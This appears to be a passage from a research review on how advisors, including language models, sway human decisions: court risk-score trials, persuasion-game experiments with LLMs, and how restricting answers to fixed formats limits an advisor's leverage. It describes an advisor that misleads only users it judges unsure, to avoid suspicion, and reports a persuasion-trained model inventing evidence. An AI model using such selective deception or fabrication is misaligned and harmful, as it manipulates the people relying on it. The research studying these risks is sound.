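An advisor that can give only a yes, a grade or a number can't use the claims and replies that make conversation persuasive. It can still benefit from the user's trust in the source, and in the experiment with faces, a bare answer moved near-certain beliefs by 20 to 29 points. None of these studies compared a one-bit answer with a conversation about the same decision, so they do not show how much the restriction reduces the advisor's influence.

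### Risk scores in court

Courts in the United States use restricted answers in real decisions. A risk score reduces a person's record to a few numbers that predict, for example, whether the person will commit another offense, and the judge can ignore it.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the introduction of risk scores in felony sentencing. Judges responded to the scores but often departed from the recommendations that came with them. The scores did not detectably reduce imprisonment or improve public safety.

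Outcomes changed for individuals even though the totals did not. In the 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. They also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

The first randomized trial, in Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which predicts whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new offense if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, summarize the result as no effect. Judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they misjudged who would reoffend about as often as judges who did not see it. An early analysis in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found suggestive evidence that the assessment led to more lenient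 decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it rated as risky.

A later, larger trial in Utah found a clear change in judges' decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA. The PSA gives two scores from 1 to 6 and a yes-or-no warning about violence, which allow 72 combinations, or at most 6.2 bits. A local formula then turns these into a recommendation. The judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and "release" here means they did not require cash bail.

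The following release rates come from the shares that Imai and colleagues report.

| Recommendation | Released when the judge did not see it | Released when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20% | 28% |
| Do not release without bail | 15% | 16% |
| All cases | 18.3% | 23.6% |

Seeing the assessment raised judges' release rate by about five percentage points, far more than chance would explain with nearly 5,000 cases in each group. Almost all of the increase came from cases with a recommendation to release. Judges who saw that recommendation still required bail or detention 72% of the time.

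A high rate of agreement can exaggerate an assessment's influence. In Utah, judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 48% of cases when the judges saw it and in 42% when they did not. Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, and the assessment added only about six points. For the same reason, the 70% figure from Wisconsin does not show that the assessment determined 70% of the decisions.

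### Why judges often ignored the scores

The economic models usually assume that the advisor knows something important that the user doesn't. The PSA uses only a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. The Utah judges could search for that history themselves, and they also had the charges and the arresting officer's account. The assessment could weigh the facts more consistently than a judge might, but it gave the judges little new information.

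The scores are also only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six instruments used before trial, which measured how well they separate people who go on to offend or miss court from those who do not. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The instruments ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

The score predicts reoffending, but judges may also want to punish or deter, so they can send someone to prison even if they believe that person is unlikely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that such aims explain some of the departures they found. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges departed from the recommendations towards longer sentences for Black defendants, which might reflect bias.

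Even judges who accept the prediction may set a different threshold for acting on it. The Utah formula recommended release in about two thirds of cases, while judges who did not see the recommendation released fewer than one person in five. A judge who requires a much lower risk than the formula does before releasing someone can learn from the score and still make the same decision as without it.

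Judges can also improve a decision by departing from a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they made good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they detained people with out-of-state addresses, even though such addresses predicted little. When a score has little influence, judges may therefore be ignoring useful advice or correcting bad advice.

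Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. That conclusion applies to scores that nobody adjusted to influence a particular judge. In Xu and Dean's model, an algorithm that has learned how a decision-maker discounts its numbers can exaggerate them to compensate.

### From wrong answers to chosen answers

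Kovach and colleagues, Cîrlig and colleagues and the court studies used real systems that made their own errors. Mishra and colleagues also used a system's real errors but selected the cars so that a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. Spillner and colleagues set the system's answers in advance in one round and deliberately weakened a model in the other. Only Dratsch and colleagues and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues planted wrong answers mainly to see whether people would follow them. No advisor in these studies chose its answers to bring about an outcome it preferred.

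Even so, the results give some idea of what such an advisor could do. In the October experiment, early-stage residents chose the wrong next step for patients with cancer in 8% of cases after a suitable estimate and 52% after a wrong one, so an advisor trying to cause this error could have raised its rate by 44 percentage points through its choice of estimate. Advanced residents chose wrongly in 12% of cases after a suitable estimate and 4% after a wrong one, so the same advisor would have gained nothing by giving them the wrong estimate.

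An advisor could also choose when to mislead. Cîrlig and colleagues found that residents were about seven times as likely to change a rating when their initial confidence was 2 as when it was 5. If an advisor could tell which cases a user was unsure about, it could give wrong answers only in those cases, where they were most likely to work, and answer honestly in the rest. Its average influence over all cases might then look small, even if it decided many of the cases it targeted.

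The number of wrong answers probably matters too. Half of the estimates in the October experiment were wrong, and the residents' confidence in the wrong ones fell. An oracle that rarely misled its user would give her far less reason to suspect it, and none of these experiments tested how often people would catch such an oracle.

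## Language models as advisors in persuasion games

Some researchers have asked language models to steer a user towards a particular decision, usually with a second language model playing the user. The theorems describe the best answering rule for such an advisor, and these experiments give some idea of whether a language model would find it.

### Working out the best rule

*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can calculate a rule when the prompt describes the whole game and tells them to be rational and self-interested. The researchers wrote 87 settings, some about persuasion and others about bargaining over how to divide a sum. They screened five models on the 62 settings for which theory gives a solution. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before answering, passed. Their outputs had correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 with the theoretical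 solutions, compared with 0.28 to 0.49 for the three ordinary chat models. A high correlation shows that a model's outputs rise and fall with the theoretical solutions, though they may still differ from them.

The main persuasion game resembles the prosecutor's. Its payoffs match those of a school that recommends students to an employer, where a third of the students are strong. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, and the school gains 1 for every student hired. Like the prosecutor, the school does best with a slanted rule. It recommends all the strong students and half of the weak ones, so two thirds of its students are hired and the employer's gains and losses cancel out.

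The other 25 settings concern repeated persuasion, which has no agreed solution. One model proposes a rule and the other accepts or rejects it. When the roles were fixed, o3 earned an average of 0.66 as the proposer, out of a possible 0.67. As the user, o3 nearly always accepted in the first round, although the rule gave it almost nothing. When the two sides swapped roles after a rejection, the proposer's average fell to 0.49. A fully honest rule would have given each side 0.33, so 0.49 is what a roughly even mix of honest and fully slanted agreements would produce. A user who can refuse a rule and propose another therefore seems to get more honest answers, at least in a game between two copies of one model. Across these settings, DeepSeek-R1 followed the predicted pattern about as closely as o3 did.

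A model that can calculate a rule may not use it unprompted. No experiment published in 2026 appears to have limited a language model with its own aim to answering with a label, a ranking or a number. The closest is the cheap-talk test by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, in which eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, could write anything but usually sent a bare number. They mostly reported the truth plus their bias. At a bias of 0.12, their messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

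Hasani Balyani and colleagues then gave the models the number of intervals in the equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The formula for the intervals is standard, so the successful models may have reproduced it from their training data.

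Using the intervals usually made the advisor worse off because the "user" was a statistical program that learned from past messages what each one meant. Against this program, an advisor that always adds 0.12 loses 0.12², or about 0.014, on average, whereas it would lose about 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. Against a person who took every number at face value, always adding 0.12 would get the advisor almost exactly its preferred decision.

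### Persuasion in free text

Most experiments don't restrict what the advisor writes. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used 475 cases from collections of human debates and arguments. In each case, one model tried to move another model, the user, towards supporting a claim. The user was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The gain was the number of points the user's position moved on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support".

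| Advisor | Average gain from one message | Average gain over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

All of these advisors are older than the models now in use, so the table probably understates what a current model could do.

Cheng and You also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by rewarding it for the gain. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, but its average gain from a single message rose only from −0.01 to 0.03. The training also helped against models that Llama had not practiced on. With Mistral-7B as the user, Llama's gain from one message rose from 1.21 to as much as 1.45.

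The choice of user model mattered more than the choice of advisor. Before any training, the smallest advisor moved Mistral five times as far with one message as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. A gain measured this way applies to a particular pair of models and is little guide to how far the same advisor would move a person. Forty-five people read 149 of the conversations and generally found the user model's changes of mind reasonable, but Cheng and You did not test the advisors' messages on people.

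They also did not compare the gains with the theoretical maximum. Suppose a user always picks the position closest to her probability that the claim is true. If she knew the advisor's answering rule and updated by Bayes's rule, no advisor could gain a full point on average. The best it could do is leave her probability exactly at the cutoffs between positions, so that she rounds up. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points over three rounds. If the user model chose its position this way, part of that gain must have come from mistakes a Bayesian user would not make, such as failing to account for the fact that the advisor would have argued for the claim whether or not it was true.

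In the more recent *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play the prosecutor in criminal trials taken from the records of London's Old Bailey. It was supposed to use only the listed evidence. Another model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three turns. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much that probability rose. With a juror that started at 10%, Qwen3-4B raised the probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterwards. The number of claims it invented rose from about one per trial to more than six.

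A Bayesian juror's average estimate would have stayed at 10% if that prior was accurate and the juror knew how the prosecutor chose his claims. The improvement therefore cannot come from a better answering rule of the kind in the theorems. Invented evidence was among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger rise in the estimate, but so were some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument. For a given amount of persuasion, Wei and colleagues reduced invented evidence most by combining instructions about acceptable tactics, examples of honest persuasion and a penalty for dishonest tactics.

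In all these experiments, the researchers gave the models an aim, through either an instruction or a reward. The results show what models can do with such an aim, but not whether a deployed oracle would have one.

### What a fixed answer format takes away

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an advisor can influence a user through free text. Framing is wording that changes the user's prior. The advisor chooses it before seeing the facts, so it is the same in every case. Signaling is the rule that links the advisor's answers to the facts. A clothing brand's slogan is framing, and its discounts are signaling if customers can learn from past sales which kinds of product the brand tends to discount.

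Framing can take the prosecutor past his 60% limit. Suppose he opens with a speech that changes the judge's prior to p, while the true share of guilty defendants remains 0.3. She will now convict on "guilty" if he says it about every guilty defendant and up to p/(1 − p) of the innocent ones. For p up to one half, the share of defendants convicted is therefore

$$0.3+0.7\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the speech leaves her prior at 0.3, she convicts 60% of defendants, as before. If it raises her prior to 0.4, she convicts 77% and is right in only 53% of cases, though she would have been right in 70% by acquitting everyone. If it raises her prior to 0.5, she convicts them all. Her mistakes come from the wrong prior, since she knows the answering rule and updates correctly.

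Let C be the set of framings available to the advisor, π an answering rule and U(c, π) the advisor's average payoff from framing c and rule π. A fixed format with k answers replaces the first of these problems with the second:

$$\max_{c\in C,\ \pi}\ U(c,\pi)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \max_{\pi\text{ with at most }k\text{ answers}}\ U(c_0,\pi).$$

Here c₀ is the wording the designers chose. The format fixes the framing and limits the advisor to k answers, but the advisor still decides which facts lead to which answer. If the designers' wording leaves the user's prior accurate, the second problem is the one that defines V(k). The prosecutor no longer gets the extra convictions from his speech, but he still gets the 60%.

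The wording of the listed answers still affects how readers interpret them, since "high risk" may alarm a reader more than "4 out of 5", and designers can easily underestimate this effect. Dütting and colleagues prove that when the answering rule is fixed, a tiny change in the user's prior can make the advisor's payoff jump. Suppose 33% of defendants are guilty, and a fixed rule gives "guilty" for all of them and for half of the innocent ones. After hearing "guilty", a judge with an accurate prior thinks the probability of guilt is just under one half, so she acquits everyone. If the wording of the form raised her prior to one third, she would convict about 66% of defendants. When the advisor can adjust its rule to the framing, its best payoff changes smoothly with the prior.

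Dütting and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 write slogans and product descriptions for a fictional clothing brand. GPT-5.2 estimated what customers would believe after reading each text, and a standard optimization program calculated the best rule for discounts. For one real brand's text, GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the combined judgments of 55 people. Both models then improved on that text, but the study measured the improvement with GPT-5.2's estimates, not with real customers. The language models did only the framing, so the study does not show whether they could have found the discount rule themselves.

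### Practicing on a simulated user

The prosecutor's best rule leaves the judge only just willing to convict, so he has to know her prior precisely. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) points out that a rule designed for an estimated prior can fail badly on the real user, even if the estimate is very close. If the prosecutor designs his best rule for a prior of 0.3 but the judge's prior is 0.29, she never convicts. The paper adjusts the rule so that it still persuades if the estimate is slightly off. For instance, a rule designed for a prior of 0.28 would persuade this judge and get 57% of defendants convicted.

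An advisor can also learn about the user by testing answers on a simulation of her. *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) studies an advisor that wants the user to take one particular action but does not know her prior. Before committing to an answering rule, the advisor can query the simulator K times. Each query describes a rule and one answer, and the simulator reports whether the user would act on that answer. Anything that persuades a skeptical user also persuades a more optimistic one, so each reply shows whether her prior is above or below some cutoff. With K replies, the advisor can sort users into as many as 2^K groups and use the best rule for each.

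In an example from Harris and colleagues, users act if they are at least 50% sure that a claim is true. Out of every 100 users, 20 have a prior of 50%, 1 has a prior of 40%, 39 have a prior of 30%, 20 have a prior of 20%, and 20 have a prior of 10%. Each group's prior is accurate, so honest answers would lead to the action in 28% of cases. Working out the best rule for each group gives the following results.

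| Queries to the simulator | How often the user acts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6% |
| 1 | 48.1% |
| 2 | 56.1% |
| 3 | 56.2% |

With no queries, the advisor does best with a rule that only just persuades users with a 20% prior. The first query separates the three highest priors from the two lowest. Depending on the answer, the second separates 50% from the two priors below it, or 20% from 10%. The third adds almost nothing because it only identifies the rare users at 40%.

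The advisor's gain comes at the users' expense, even though it only ever answers "yes" or "no". With no queries, it says "yes" whenever the claim is true and in a quarter of the cases where it is false. A user with a 50% prior who follows these answers is right 87.5% of the time. After two queries, the advisor has identified her as a user who needs no convincing, so it says "yes" to her every time, and she is right only half the time.

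Harris and colleagues show that if the simulator's estimate of the user's prior is usually close, the advisor can choose a slightly more cautious strategy and lose little. But they offer only three examples of a language model as the simulator. In these, GPT-4 reasons correctly about simple purchases, such as whether to buy a designer bag from a stranger in an alley. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) argues that simulated users need to reproduce realistic human decisions, including departures from Bayes's rule. Language models also differ greatly as users. In Cheng and You's experiment, a single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral by 1.48 points and Llama by 0.23. An advisor that had practiced only on Mistral would therefore badly overestimate its influence on Llama, and might misjudge its influence on a person just as badly.
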